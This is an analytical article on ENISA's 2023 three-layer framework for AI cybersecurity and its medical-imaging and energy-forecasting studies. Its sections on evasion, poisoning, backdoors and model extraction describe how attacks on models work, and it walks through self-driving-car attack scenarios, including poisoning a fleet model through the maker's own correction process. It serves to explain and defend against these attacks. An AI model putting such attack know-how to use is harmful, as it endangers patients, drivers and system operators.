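# ENISA's three-layer framework of cybersecurity practices for AI and its studies of medical imaging and electricity forecasting

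## What ENISA published in June 2023 and why

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) is the EU's centre of expertise on the security of computers, networks and data. In June 2023 it published *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), which sorts practices for securing artificial intelligence (AI) into three layers. Layer I covers the general security of the systems that host AI, Layer II covers security problems specific to AI, and Layer III covers particular sectors such as health and energy. ENISA published two worked studies alongside the framework, each about an invented but realistic AI system. One system helps radiologists detect osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, from X-rays. The other helps an electricity supplier forecast the next day's demand.

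### What ENISA may do

The European Union set up ENISA in 2004 and gave it its present mandate in the *Cybersecurity Act* (2019). The Act gives it mostly advisory tasks, described with verbs such as "assist", "support", "promote" and "contribute". ENISA gives opinions on EU policy and law, publishes guidelines and good practices, trains public bodies, and runs a large cybersecurity exercise every two years. It also serves as the secretariat for the network of national incident response teams and helps Member States with incidents on request. It comes closest to making rules when it drafts certification schemes, which are sets of requirements that an evaluator can use to certify a product.

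None of these tasks lets ENISA order a company to repair a system or fine one that refuses. National competent authorities, which each Member State appoints for a field such as cybersecurity or AI, are responsible for supervision. The ENISA Advisory Group (2025), a panel of outside experts, still described the agency's role in AI as guidance, best practice, training and information exchange.

ENISA's supporting role may grow. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a replacement for the Cybersecurity Act. According to the Commission's *Cybersecurity Act* page, ENISA would issue early alerts of cyber threats to companies. The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026) shows that national governments were still asking in May for clarification of those alerts and of a proposed ransomware helpdesk.

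The framework and the two studies are not legally binding. All three carry the same legal notice, which describes them as "for information purposes only" and disclaims responsibility for any use of them. A hospital can ignore the framework without breaking a rule, though it may well break another rule if it leaves its systems unsecured.

### Why the framework appeared when it did

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would require high-risk AI systems to have adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The proposal relied on technical standards to define "adequate" in practice. Standards take years to write, and Polemi and Praça thought the AI standards would most likely not be ready before the law entered into force. Until they were ready, developers would have to secure their systems without agreed guidance on how to do it. Polemi and Praça offered a collection of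 good practices to use in the meantime.

ENISA had already published a study of threats to AI in 2020 and one on securing machine learning in 2021. Polemi and Praça write that the two studies did not fully cover the life of an AI system (from first concept to decommissioning), the infrastructure around it or its supply chain. The Commission also saw a need for practices that went beyond machine learning and asked ENISA to collect them. It also asked which cybersecurity requirements for AI existed at EU and national level, and how national authorities monitored and enforced them, which is why the guidance document includes a survey of regulators.

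Besides the shortage of advice, the many existing practices for buildings, networks, software and data were spread across separate documents, and Polemi and Praça thought that people working on AI had difficulty telling which ones applied to them. At one point they conclude that no new standards or laws are needed, only targeted guidelines, best practices and evaluation tools. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about late standards, but they most likely meant that nothing was needed beyond the standards and laws already in preparation.

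The framework assumes that an AI system is one more asset inside an organisation's ICT infrastructure, meaning the buildings, networks, computers, software, data and people among which it runs. The European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity* states that AI systems never function standalone. The framework's main recommendation is therefore to treat AI security as an addition to the security work an organisation already does. If the assumption is right, a hospital with well-run networks and accounts has already done a good part of the work of securing an AI system.

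### The reports of 7 June and their readers

ENISA released four reports that day, to coincide with a conference on AI and cybersecurity. Its announcement, *Is Secure and Trusted AI Possible?*, lists the framework, the two scenario studies and a report on research needs. The research report identifies five needs, including better tools for penetration testing, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, ENISA recommends more testing and collaboration to limit cybersecurity risks* also highlighted the report's call for test beds for studying AI security tools. The report is advice for research funders and has little bearing on what a hospital or an electricity supplier should do.

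ENISA's two scenario studies, both titled *Cybersecurity and Privacy in AI* (2023), apply the same method to medical imaging and electricity grids. Each first describes the system's purpose, the people involved, the data, the algorithms and the other assets. ENISA then sets security and privacy requirements, lists what could go wrong, and matches measures to each problem. It also tries to advise on trade-offs, because a measure that protects a system or its data can make the system perform worse.

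Neither study is a complete checklist for its sector. ENISA chose the algorithms by desk research and concedes that others might suit the task better. It asks organisations to reassess its assumptions before they apply the analysis to themselves. It also tells them to consult traditional security standards, since a machine-learning system faces all the ordinary threats too.

The intended readership is very wide. Polemi and Praça list the framework's readers as designers, developers, manufacturers, operators, suppliers, auditors, legislators, policymakers, professional users and national authorities. The scenario studies have a more technical audience of AI developers and security and privacy specialists, but ENISA also addresses them to "all actors", public or private. An engineer who has to clean training data and an official who has to plan inspections need different documents, which is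 one reason to doubt that both can find their next step in a single framework.

### Security in a few terms

Security specialists usually divide their subject into three aims. In the osteoporosis system, *confidentiality* means that only people entitled to see a patient's scan can see it. *Integrity* means that nobody can tamper with the scan on its way from the scanner to the radiologist. *Availability* means that the software responds when the radiologist needs it.

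A *threat* is anything that could cause harm. The definition in the Cybersecurity Act covers any circumstance, event or action that could damage systems or the people who use them, so it takes in accidents as well as attacks, and Polemi and Praça count human error and floods alongside hackers. A *vulnerability* is the weakness that lets the harm happen, and a *control* is a measure that reduces the risk. Suppose that a former employee of the electricity supplier could log in and alter tomorrow's forecast. The tampering is the threat, the account that nobody closed is the vulnerability, and a rule that accounts close on the day people leave is the control. (Polemi and Praça print "vulnerability" as the last item in a list of types of threat. It looks like a slip, and a confusing one, since both scenario studies depend on keeping the two apart.)

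*Risk analysis* means asking, for each asset, what threatens it, how exposed it is and how bad the result would be, then giving each threat a risk level. *Risk treatment* means deciding what to do about those risks. Removing a risk can cost more than it is worth, so Polemi and Praça recommend a cost-benefit analysis to decide which risks the organisation is willing to accept. The electricity supplier might close old accounts at once, because a false forecast could be serious and closing them costs little, but accept that its forecasting dashboard will sometimes be down for an hour.

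### How a model learns, and three ways to attack it

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples, unlike an ordinary program, which follows rules that a programmer wrote. In ENISA's medical scenario, the examples are old X-rays that radiologists have labelled according to whether the patient had osteoporosis. During training, an algorithm compares the model's answer for each image with the radiologist's label and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors.

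Once the model is in use, the medical practice's computer sends a new patient's X-ray, age, sex and body mass index to a cloud server, and the model returns a probability that the bone shows the disease. The radiologist uses both the image and that probability to make the diagnosis. The practice then replaces the patient's name with a code and adds the record to a database that its data scientists use to improve the model. Because training continues in this way, problems in daily use can affect the next version.

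In an *evasion* attack, the attacker changes the input to a model in use, often very slightly, without changing the model itself. Altering a few pixels too subtly for a radiologist to notice might turn a high probability of osteoporosis into a low one.

*Poisoning* usually happens earlier. The attacker alters the training data, the labels or the model itself so that the model learns the wrong thing. For example, someone who relabelled a batch of images of diseased bones as healthy could produce a model that misses similar cases for as long as it is used.

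*Disclosure* is a leak of the model's parameters, configuration or training data. An outsider who can send the osteoporosis model enough queries might build a copy of it or work out whether a particular patient's scan was used to train it.

The traditional security goals of confidentiality and integrity still apply to AI, since evasion and poisoning damage integrity and disclosure damages confidentiality. It is less clear whether traditional controls are adequate, and how much of Layer II is new depends largely on the attack. Password checks won't detect a doctored X-ray submitted through a valid account, which is a decent argument for giving AI its own layer. But an attacker who wants to relabel training images must first get into the database, and keeping intruders out of databases is ordinary security work.

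### Three laws in the background

The AI Act, which was a proposal in June 2023 and became law in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. The NIS 2 directive of 2022 requires organisations important to the functioning of society to assess and reduce their cybersecurity risks. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data, including by AI, and ENISA took the privacy requirements in both scenario studies from it.

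The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk mainly by what they are for, although Polemi and Praça briefly describe high-risk systems as those that process personal data. ENISA's scenario studies give better examples: biometric identification and the running of critical infrastructure. The related rules are still changing. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), national governments agreed in October on a position for simplifying the EU's rules on data protection, privacy and cyber incident reporting.

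### What would count as evidence that the layers help

Sorting controls into layers is useful if it changes what organisations do. For example, a hospital might realise it had never listed its training images as something to protect, or an electricity supplier might drop a measure that makes sense only for medical data. Otherwise, the framework only reorganises existing controls. The most direct test would compare organisations that used the framework with similar ones that did not, but the June 2023 package contains no such comparison.

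The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind has limits. The framework is a synthesis of documents, so it can show what advice exists and where it has gaps, but not whether anyone follows the advice or whether it works. The scenario studies go further by working from a described system to a list of controls. But ENISA invented the systems, so no attacker has tested those controls.

Researchers can test a control properly in an experiment by attacking a model with and without it and measuring both the protection and the loss of accuracy, though results from a research dataset may not hold in a clinic. Surveys of authorities and practitioners give a closer view of real organisations, but they depend on what people choose to report and on who replies. Incident records cover real attacks, but they leave out every attack that nobody noticed and most of those that the victim kept quiet about.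 This is a serious gap because a successful poisoning may look like nothing more than a model that is sometimes wrong.

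## The three layers, step by step

Polemi and Praça built the framework by reading other documents. They took definitions from standards and from a European taxonomy of cybersecurity terms, then checked how the standards relate those concepts to one another. They reviewed adopted and proposed EU laws and gathered standards and good practices from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They also looked for practical tools and for guidance in sectors that EU law treats as critical. They give no search terms or rule for choosing documents, so a second team doing the same review could easily end up with a different list.

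A synthesis like this can put scattered advice into a sensible order, but it doesn't test the advice. When Polemi and Praça name a control against poisoning, they show that someone recommends it, but not how many attacks it stops or how much it reduces accuracy. Most of the AI-specific controls come from ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), where ENISA warned that nobody had validated them in depth.

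Polemi and Praça followed five design principles. The framework should be *inclusive*, building on past experience, and *holistic*, covering the infrastructure around an AI system as well as its parts. It should also be *expandable*, so that later developments fit into the same three layers, *multi-use*, so that it helps people in any sector, and *international* in the material it draws on. All five are reasons to include more material. None helps an author decide that a document is too weak or too loosely related to list, and the framework is crowded in places.

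The order of the layers follows from the premise that an AI system is an asset inside an organisation's ICT infrastructure. Polemi and Praça break the system into data sources, data, algorithms, models, users, and the processes for implementing it, managing its data and testing it. These parts sit among the organisation's other assets and share their weaknesses. So an organisation should first secure the infrastructure, then address what is specific to AI, then add what its sector requires.

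Suppose a hospital buys a tool that marks likely fractures on X-rays. The supplier trained the model, and the hospital will run it on its own server.

### Layer I: the infrastructure around the AI

Layer I begins with a model of an infrastructure as a pyramid of six blocks, which Polemi had used in a 2017 book on the security of ports. In the hospital they would look like this:

1. Infrastructure: the building, the server room and other physical assets.
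2. Telecoms: the networks and network equipment that carry the images.
3. IT applications and technologies: the hospital's software, including the fracture tool.
4. Sector services: digital services such as online radiology reports.
5. Data and data processes: the X-rays and patient records, and the handling of them.
6. Users and procedures: radiologists, outside companies, connected devices and working rules.

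The first and last of the six blocks are physical, and the four between them are digital. Confidentiality, integrity and availability matter in all six, so the hospital has to ask who could read, alter or cut off access to each asset. This exercise is useful for an organisation that sees security as the network team's job. It isn't specific to AI, and a hospital could have done it before buying the tool.

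The model fits AI a little awkwardly. Polemi and Praça place AI systems in the third block, among the applications, but they also say that an AI system includes data and users, which belong in the fifth and sixth. A hospital that took the diagram literally might protect the fracture tool's software but overlook the people who label its training images.

The next step is risk management, which Polemi and Praça treat as the basic practice of the whole layer. To find threats, the hospital can use ENISA's annual report on the threat landscape or similar surveys. To choose controls, it can use ISO 27002, a general catalogue of security controls, or shorter lists from security organisations. For the method, Polemi and Praça provide a seven-row table of ENISA publications on risk assessment, in which one publication appears twice. The oldest, on cloud computing, dates from 2009. Two others concern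 risk assessment for whole nations and for companies that provide services such as electronic signatures. A hospital's security officer would have to work out alone which of these to read.

Risk also depends on who might attack. Polemi and Praça describe an attacker by means, motive and opportunity, and an attack needs all three. A criminal gang that extorts money from hospitals has the motive and the means, and gets an opportunity if a hospital leaves a weak service open to the internet. A patient with a doubtful injury claim might have a motive to make the tool report a fracture but would probably lack the means. Considering all three should give more realistic risk levels than assuming an all-powerful attacker. The layer lists ten kinds of attacker, including insiders, state-sponsored groups, industrial spies and "script kiddies" (novices who run attack tools that others wrote). No standard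 classification exists, and ENISA counted 11 types in 2021.

Certification lets the hospital rely on somebody else's checks. The main standard is ISO/IEC 15408, known as the Common Criteria, which sets out principles for assessing the security of ICT products. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, defines the minimum an evaluator must do. An evaluator can use methods built on these standards to assess the server that hosts the fracture model. In 2023 nobody could do the same for the model itself, because there were no methods yet for working out what a certification scheme for AI products should require.

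The last part of Layer I surveys EU law. Polemi and Praça single out the NIS 2 directive, the Cybersecurity Act and the GDPR as the most important instruments. They add the Cyber Resilience Act, then still a proposal, which sets security rules for makers of digital products. All of these could affect the hospital or its supplier. The survey also covers the EU's common security and defence policy and the European Chips Act, though there seems to be little a hospital could do about either. Polemi and Praça consider the body of law mature and think the remaining work is to turn legal requirements into design specifications and concrete tests.

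Each layer closes with a list of "new challenges", meaning problems that existing practice leaves open. For Layer I these mostly come from the fact that AI systems change:

- Organisations need to repeat risk assessments as the system changes and combine them with tools that detect unusual behaviour.
- They need a widely accepted scale for measuring AI threats, one that also reflects social and ethical values.
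- Existing classifications of attackers need to cover the motives, abilities and psychology of people who attack AI.
- An evaluation against a fixed set of requirements can soon go out of date, so checks on whether a product conforms to the rules should continue throughout its life.

For the hospital, the first and last points would mean redoing part of the risk analysis whenever the supplier updates the model. Polemi and Praça don't say how often to repeat the analysis or how large a change should trigger it. They also call for a scale of AI threats but don't propose one.

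The framework also says here that no new standards are needed. Standards bodies still continued to develop them. By October 2023, a European standard on AI risk management was under preparation, according to Polemi's conference slides, *The proposed Framework for AI good Cybersecurity Practices (FAICP)* (2023). The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) then published a standard of baseline security requirements for AI, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025). According to arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, the risks that prompted it include data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read. Layer II has no entry for indirect prompt injection.

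### Layer II: what is specific to AI

Layer II assumes that the hardware under the AI system is trustworthy, which is roughly what Layer I is meant to achieve. It covers AI law, types of AI, assets, threats, risk management, standards, ethics, tools and research networks.

Polemi and Praça describe seven types of AI: computer vision, expert systems, machine learning, multi-agent systems, natural language processing, robotics and speech recognition. The types overlap, and the fracture tool, for example, does computer vision using machine learning, probably deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The distinction that matters for security is how far a person can inspect the system's reasoning. An expert system works from rules that experts supplied, typically of the form "if this, then that", and an auditor can read them. A deep-learning model has only its learned parameters,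 which reveal very little about its reasoning. Polemi and Praça therefore regard machine learning and deep learning as the main security problem, and most of the layer concerns them.

They also warn about "no-code" AI platforms, on which people without technical skills can build a model in minutes. If every employee can train models, they argue, nobody will be able to assess whether all those models are fair, private and transparent. They recommend strong auditing tools and a policy that every user understands and follows. In the hospital, this would apply to an administrator who builds a model to predict missed appointments without telling the IT department.

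To work out what needs protection, the hospital can use ENISA's life cycle for AI, which runs through stages such as collecting data, training, deploying and monitoring. ENISA based it on machine learning because it judged a single life cycle for every AI technique too ambitious. Alongside it come six classes of asset:

- Data: the X-rays that the supplier used for training and testing.
- Models: the algorithm, its parameters and its settings.
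- Artefacts: supporting material such as data governance policies and statistical descriptions of the data.
- Actors: data owners, data scientists, engineers and the companies that provide models.
- Processes: collecting and preparing data, choosing features, training and tuning.
- Environment and tools: software libraries, machine-learning platforms and programming environments.

This list is probably the most practical part of Layer II for organisations new to AI, because they can't assess risks to assets they haven't listed. A hospital's inventory will usually include its servers, but it is much less likely to include the supplier's training images or the open-source library that reads them.

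Polemi and Praça also want the risk assessment to cover loss of transparency, interpretability and accountability, and loss of control over bias, as well as technical and physical threats. They follow NIST in treating AI systems as "socio-technical", meaning that harm can come from the way people and society interact with the technology. If the fracture tool missed more fractures in one group of patients than in another, they would count this as a threat even without an attack. That seems reasonable for a hospital, since the patient is harmed either way. But they also ask for an analysis, before anyone estimates the risk, of how social threats affect individuals with different psychological profiles, groups, organisations, democracies and society as a whole, and no hospital could carry that out for an X-ray tool.

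### Five threats and their controls

Layer II centres on five threats to machine learning. The previous section covered the first three, which are evasion, poisoning and disclosure. The fourth is the compromise of a component, such as a software library, and the fifth is failure of the application. Polemi and Praça recommend controls for each.

| Threat | What it could mean for the fracture tool | Recommended controls |
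|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Someone alters an X-ray so that the tool misses a fracture | Tools that detect manipulated inputs; adversarial training; models to which attacks transfer less easily |
| Poisoning | Someone slips wrongly labelled X-rays into the training data | Upkeep of component security over time; a check on the model's exposure; a larger training set; cleaning of the training data |
| Model or data disclosure | The model's parameters or the training X-rays leak | Access control; federated learning |
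| Compromise of components | An attacker exploits a flaw in an open-source library inside the tool | Compliance with protection policies; inclusion in security operations and the asset inventory; security checks on libraries |
| Failure or malfunction | A badly formed image file crashes the tool | Reduction of bias; evaluation for the conditions of use; explainability |

Polemi and Praça describe each control in a phrase or a sentence, so a reader needs ENISA's 2021 study to understand how most of them work. In *adversarial training*, the developers attack their own model, collect the altered images that fool it, and add them to the training set so that the model learns to handle them. A detection tool might be a small additional network that the developers train to recognise manipulated images. An attacker who can't see inside the model can train a substitute on similar data, find images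 that fool the substitute, and try them on the real tool. This weakness transfers less readily in some families of algorithms than in others, and developers can take that into account when choosing one.

A larger training set helps against poisoning by diluting the bad examples. If an attacker plants 100 wrongly labelled X-rays, they make up a tenth of a set of 1,000 but only a thousandth of a set of 100,000. ENISA cautions that dilution helps more against attackers who want to make the model generally worse than against those who want to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden flaw that the attacker can trigger later. The additional data must also come from a trustworthy source, or the hospital's supplier may add more poisoned examples. Cleaning means finding and removing suspicious examples before training. The exposure check covers how widely other people share or study the same model design, and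 ENISA advises against reusing a model from the internet without checking it.

*Federated learning* deals with leaks of training data. Several hospitals could train one model together while each keeps its X-rays on its own server instead of sending them to a central store. Access control is the ordinary practice of letting people reach only what their job requires. A radiologist might be allowed to submit an image to the tool but not to access its configuration.

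Almost none of the controls for compromised components are specific to AI. A security team would check software libraries and keep an inventory for any program. The controls for failure fit the threat poorly. Polemi and Praça describe this threat as a breakdown caused by bad input or by an error that the software doesn't handle, and then recommend less bias, better evaluation and explainability. A thorough evaluation might catch a file that crashes the tool, but reducing bias would not. The list also omits the obvious measure of checking each image's format before the model receives it.

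The hospital also can't apply many of these controls itself. It didn't train the model, so the supplier has to do the adversarial training, clean the data and choose the algorithm. The hospital mostly handles access control, the asset inventory and monitoring, which a good Layer I programme would already include. It could ask the supplier about the other controls before signing the contract, but Polemi and Praça don't divide the work between a system's builders and its buyers.

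### Trustworthiness

In Layer II, security controls are meant to protect an AI system's *trustworthiness*, meaning confidence that it will behave within specified norms. Polemi and Praça describe 11 properties that contribute to trustworthiness and borrow a grouping from NIST. Accuracy, reliability, robustness and security are technical properties that designers control directly and can measure with standard criteria. Safety, explainability and privacy depend more on how people use and perceive the system. Fairness, accountability and transparency express wider social values. Resiliency, the remaining property, means limiting the damage from an attack, recovering, and becoming stronger afterwards.

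The differences between several similar-sounding technical terms matter when a hospital writes a contract. The fracture tool is *accurate* if its findings match reality. It is *reliable* if it maintains a minimum level of performance and gives consistent results within acceptable statistical error. It is *robust* if it maintains an agreed minimum under any circumstances, which is a very strong demand if taken literally. A tool could be highly accurate on the supplier's test images and still fail on images from the hospital's older scanner.

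Improving one property can also weaken another. ENISA points out that a model whose decisions are easier to understand may be easier to fool, because the attacker understands them too. Polemi and Praça recommend explainability as a control but don't mention this risk. They also don't rank the properties, so the hospital has to decide how much security it would give up for a tool that can show a radiologist why it marked a particular bone.

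### When has a model passed a security test?

A tester of ordinary software usually knows the right answer in advance. If a billing program should charge €50 and charges €60, it has failed. Testers call the source of the right answer a *test oracle*. Machine learning often lacks one, because people use models for cases whose answers they don't already know. If a tester changes an X-ray slightly and the fracture tool changes its finding, the tester can't always tell whether the new finding is wrong or corrects an earlier mistake.

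Polemi and Praça take this problem from an ETSI draft and give other reasons why testing AI is hard. A system that keeps learning may pass a test today and become less secure later. Because the training data shape the system's behaviour, a fault may not appear in the program code. The ETSI draft divides testing into three parts: ways to generate test cases, ways to reach a verdict, and criteria for deciding when testing is sufficient.

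ETSI's later report, *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), describes some ways to test without an oracle. In differential testing, the tester gives the same image to two models and investigates when they disagree. In metamorphic testing, the tester checks a relation that should hold whatever the right answer is. For example, turning an X-ray by two degrees shouldn't make the model stop detecting a fracture. Both methods can expose errors without a known answer, but neither can prove a finding correct, since two models may share a mistake. One measure for deciding when to stop testing is neuron coverage, the share of a neural network's units that the tests have activated.

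ETSI does not cover integration testing, which tests the model together with the systems around it, but says it is necessary. The hospital would still have to check whether the tool works safely with its image archive and user accounts. For broader testing, it could use a separate ETSI report, which according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems* provides measures of correctness, robustness, freedom from bias and security.

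### Standards, tools and open problems

An annex to the framework lists 22 AI-related standards and reports from ETSI, ISO and the engineers' association IEEE. It arranges them by stage of the AI life cycle, so a developer preparing data can see which documents concern data. Seven of the 12 ISO entries were still under development in June 2023, though one of these, an overview of ethical and social concerns, also appears as a finished document.

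The tools are easier to put to use:

- The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence is a questionnaire with which an organisation can assess its own system.
- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, offers a scheme for classifying AI systems and a collection of tools for trustworthy AI.
- MITRE ATLAS is a database of attack techniques and case studies.
- Microsoft's Counterfit automates security tests on AI models.
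- GuardAI simulates malicious inputs and natural noise to measure a model's robustness.

The hospital could fill in the questionnaire itself and ask the supplier for results from a tool like Counterfit. The section on ethics is much more mixed. Its short list includes the European Commission's ethics guidelines, a magazine column for lawyers and a LinkedIn post about brain-inspired technology, without indicating which deserves more weight.

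The new challenges of Layer II include several of these difficulties. Because the threats are technical, social, ethical and legal, security experts need to work with data scientists, psychologists, social scientists and lawyers. Organisations must reassess threats to machine learning throughout a system's life and watch how they interact with the rest of the infrastructure. Risk assessments must cover properties such as fairness and explainability. Testers still have no general way to decide whether a model has passed.

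### Layer III: four sectors

Layer III covers energy, health, cars and telecoms. Polemi and Praça chose these because they were the sectors for which they found relevant guidelines, not because they face the greatest danger. Finance, for instance, is not included.

The energy entry describes a sector full of connected devices, from sensors on pipelines to robots that inspect drilling rigs, many with known weaknesses. It names sources of trouble such as remote maintenance, outdated control systems and suppliers with little security culture. Almost all of this is about industrial computing in general. One of the four documents the entry lists is a presentation on artificial intelligence for the cybersecurity of energy systems. Judging by its title, it is about using AI to defend those systems rather than securing AI itself. The entry doesn't mention forecasting electricity demand, the subject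 of ENISA's own energy study.

The health entry should be the one that helps the hospital. It identifies three ways into a connected medical device:

- through the device itself, for example by way of old software that nobody has updated;
- through its communication channels, where an attacker might intercept wireless signals and then pose as an authorised user;
- through web applications and related software, from which an attacker could steal passwords.

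These dangers are real, and the entry illustrates them with a 2020 ransomware attack that disrupted more than 400 hospitals. But none of the three is specific to AI, although this layer is meant to be the most specific. The examples are mostly devices such as insulin pumps and glucose meters, and the entry doesn't mention medical images, diagnostic models or training data. It refers to European guidance on the cybersecurity of medical devices and closes with four documents to read: a standard of definitions for AI in health care, a white paper from a United Nations focus group, and two ENISA reports, one on smart hospitals and one on replacing patients' names with codes.

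The hospital may also want to know whether the AI Act would treat the fracture tool as high-risk. Polemi and Praça wrongly describe high-risk systems as those that process personal data, which would include a shop's recommendation system and could exclude software that helps to run a power grid. They also say that Layer III will list the high-risk systems, but no such list appears. A hospital that relied on their description might classify its fracture tool correctly for the wrong reason, and then misclassify the next system it bought.

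The entry on cars is the strongest of the four because it draws on a study that deals with attacks on AI in detail. That study, *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, is a 2021 report by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues for ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It works through five hypothetical attacks on self-driving cars. Polemi and Praça give each attack only a line, but the report describes its steps, its likely impact, how easily someone would notice it, how far the damage could spread, and what countermeasures to take.

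In the first scenario, an attacker puts stickers or paint on a road sign so that passing cars misread it. The damage stays local, and a car could defend itself by comparing the sign with a digital map. In the second, the attacker breaks into the car's dashboard computer over the internet and alters data that the planning software relies on, which could make the car accelerate instead of braking.

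In the third scenario, the attacker puts up signs that look like stop signs but read "SHOP". Cars stop at them and report something odd. A human operator at the manufacturer sees that the signs aren't real stop signs and trains the model to ignore them. Once the whole fleet has the update, the attacker covers the T on a real stop sign with an H so that cars will ignore it. The attacker has poisoned the model through the manufacturer's own procedure for correcting mistakes, without breaking into a database.

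In the fourth scenario, an intruder on the manufacturer's server sends out a false update that stops cars from detecting pedestrians. In the fifth, an attacker jams the car's sensors or feeds it false satellite positioning data.

These scenarios partly support the order of the layers. The second and fourth begin with a conventional break-in, and Dede and colleagues answer the fourth with 16 countermeasures that are nearly all standard security, such as audit logs, access reviews and protected updates. The first and third need defences designed for the model itself. For both, the study recommends "hardening" against adversarial attacks, but it also acknowledges that adversarial training protects against only a limited set of attacks and affects accuracy and training time.

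Dede and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they trained a model to find traffic signs in photographs of German roads and then attacked it. Slight changes across one image, which contained two signs, made the model report more than 100. A sticker-sized change to another image made it read a "keep right" sign as "priority road". Each result comes from a single digitally edited image, so the experiment shows that such errors are possible but not how often an attack would succeed on a road. It also didn't test any defence. The study cites work on real vehicles, including a case in which researchers used black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign and a Tesla read it as 85. Even so, Dede and colleagues concluded in 2021 that knowledge of attacks on AI in cars came only from theory and from experiments in controlled settings.

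The telecoms entry is the thinnest. It describes four uses of AI (tuning networks, answering customers, predicting faults and detecting fraud) but no attacks on them. It then lists a specification from the International Telecommunication Union, which gives engineers a common vocabulary and architecture for machine learning in 5G networks, and a Dutch report on the risks of AI in telecoms and how an authority might supervise it.

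So a large part of Layer III is a reading list with an introduction to each sector. Only the entry on cars describes attacks on AI models, and none of the four entries matches threats to controls the way Layer II does. Readers have to open the listed documents to find out what to do, and some of those are only loosely related to AI security.

Polemi and Praça seem aware of the problem. The first new challenge they list for this layer is threats that every sector shares. They find the existing advice on these too fragmented to guide anyone. They recommend that companies work together through information sharing and analysis centres, where organisations from one sector exchange warnings about threats. They also want each sector to publish a list of its own problems and remedies as lessons for the others. ENISA's two scenario studies begin to do this for health and energy. The European Commission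 says they were published alongside the framework because each business domain has its own security requirements and threats.

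## What the framework adds to the documents it draws on

Polemi and Praça built the framework from existing documents, so its value has to come from what they selected, how they arranged it and which gaps they found. A sympathetic reader could think the arrangement alone justifies the framework, while a sceptic could reply that an organisation would do better to read the originals.

### The case for putting old advice in order

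If the company that makes the fracture tool asks its data scientists to secure it, they will probably turn to research on attacks against models, because that is the literature they know. They might build a filter for suspicious training images, but many of their colleagues may know the administrator password for the database that holds the labels. Anyone with that password can relabel the images after the filter has run. A team that started with Layer I would deal with the password before building the filter.

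ENISA's 2021 study, *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, gives this argument some support. It lists 37 controls, of which 11 are organisational, 10 are classic technical measures and 16 are specific to machine learning. The categories are rough, since ENISA counts the cleaning of training data as a classic measure. Still, a team that looked only at the controls specific to machine learning would miss more than half the list, including access rights, asset inventories and incident response.

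A manager could also use the layers to divide the work, giving Layer I to security staff, Layer II to data scientists and Layer III to people who know the sector. A radiologist, for example, would then not need to read about network equipment. Polemi and Praça do not assign the layers this way, and neither do the slides from Polemi's October 2023 talk on the framework.

The approach also requires little extra work from a hospital that already follows ISO 27001, which sets requirements for managing information security, because the hospital can add the fracture tool to its existing risk assessment.

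Polemi claimed more than this in the talk, saying the framework would help people find existing standards and practices, identify their own security requirements, and monitor and enforce compliance. A well-ordered list is enough for the first of these, but monitoring and enforcement need instructions definite enough for one person to follow and another to check. In the slides, Polemi also lists the step from policy requirements to design principles as an open challenge, so a good deal of that work remained to be done.

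### The case that the layers only relabel it

ISO 27001 already requires an organisation to assess the risks to its information and choose controls, and ISO 27002 supplies a catalogue of them. Neither exempts AI. Even without Layer I, a hospital that applied both standards properly would list the fracture tool as an asset, assess what could go wrong with it and restrict access to it.

Layer II draws just as heavily on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI, and on ENISA's 2021 study. That study already contained the central idea of adding AI-specific measures to ordinary ones. ENISA explained that it had deliberately included conventional controls because measures specific to machine learning would give only a partial picture of the work. It had reviewed more than 200 documents, about half on security. It also marked the life-cycle stages at which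 each control applies, but Polemi and Praça left those markings out.

If the sceptic is right, the framework could even do some harm. It summarises a study that itself summarised research, and a reader who stops at the framework may never see the details that make the advice usable. The advice on poisoning is a good test because its source and successor are both clear.

### Tracing the advice on poisoning

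ENISA's 2021 study links 13 controls to poisoning, and the framework's text includes four of them. Three of the missing nine concern access rights, identity checks and data security, and arguably belong in Layer I. That doesn't explain why the framework also omits the advice to control all the data a model uses, check that the data's sources are reliable, choose a model design that resists poisoning, and test the finished model for signs of it.

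The framework doesn't mention testing the finished model, which is probably its most serious omission, since cleaning the data will always miss something. ENISA's example of such a test is STRIP, in which the tester disturbs the inputs, for instance by laying other images over them, and watches how much the predictions vary. The predictions of a model without a backdoor should become erratic, while a model with one tends to keep giving the attacker's chosen answer as long as the hidden trigger is in the picture. ENISA warns that STRIP can be very slow and may not be feasible for large datasets.

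For an instruction to change what people do, it should be clear who acts, what they do and how anyone checks. Polemi and Praça name nobody to carry out their four instructions and give no way to check them. The 2021 study fills in some of this:

- *Maintain the security of components over time.* ENISA explains this as regularly looking for new attacks and defences and reassessing the system. Its practical example, from ISO 27001, ISO 27002 and NIST's general catalogue of controls, is a regular audit followed by an action plan. A manager can check that both exist.
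- *Assess the model's exposure.* Besides checking models from the internet, ENISA recommends models whose threats are well understood and for which controls exist. The annex that shows how to implement each control is blank for this one.
- *Enlarge the training set.* ENISA's example is data augmentation, which usually means adding altered copies of existing examples, such as slightly rotated X-rays. This is a doubtful remedy. If a developer copies every image equally often, the poisoned images multiply along with the rest and make up the same share as before. Diluting them takes new, clean data.
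- *Clean the training data.* ENISA takes several techniques from the research literature. One, known as RONI ("reject on negative impact"), drops examples that make the model less accurate when the developer adds them. Another is to have a person review the most important data.

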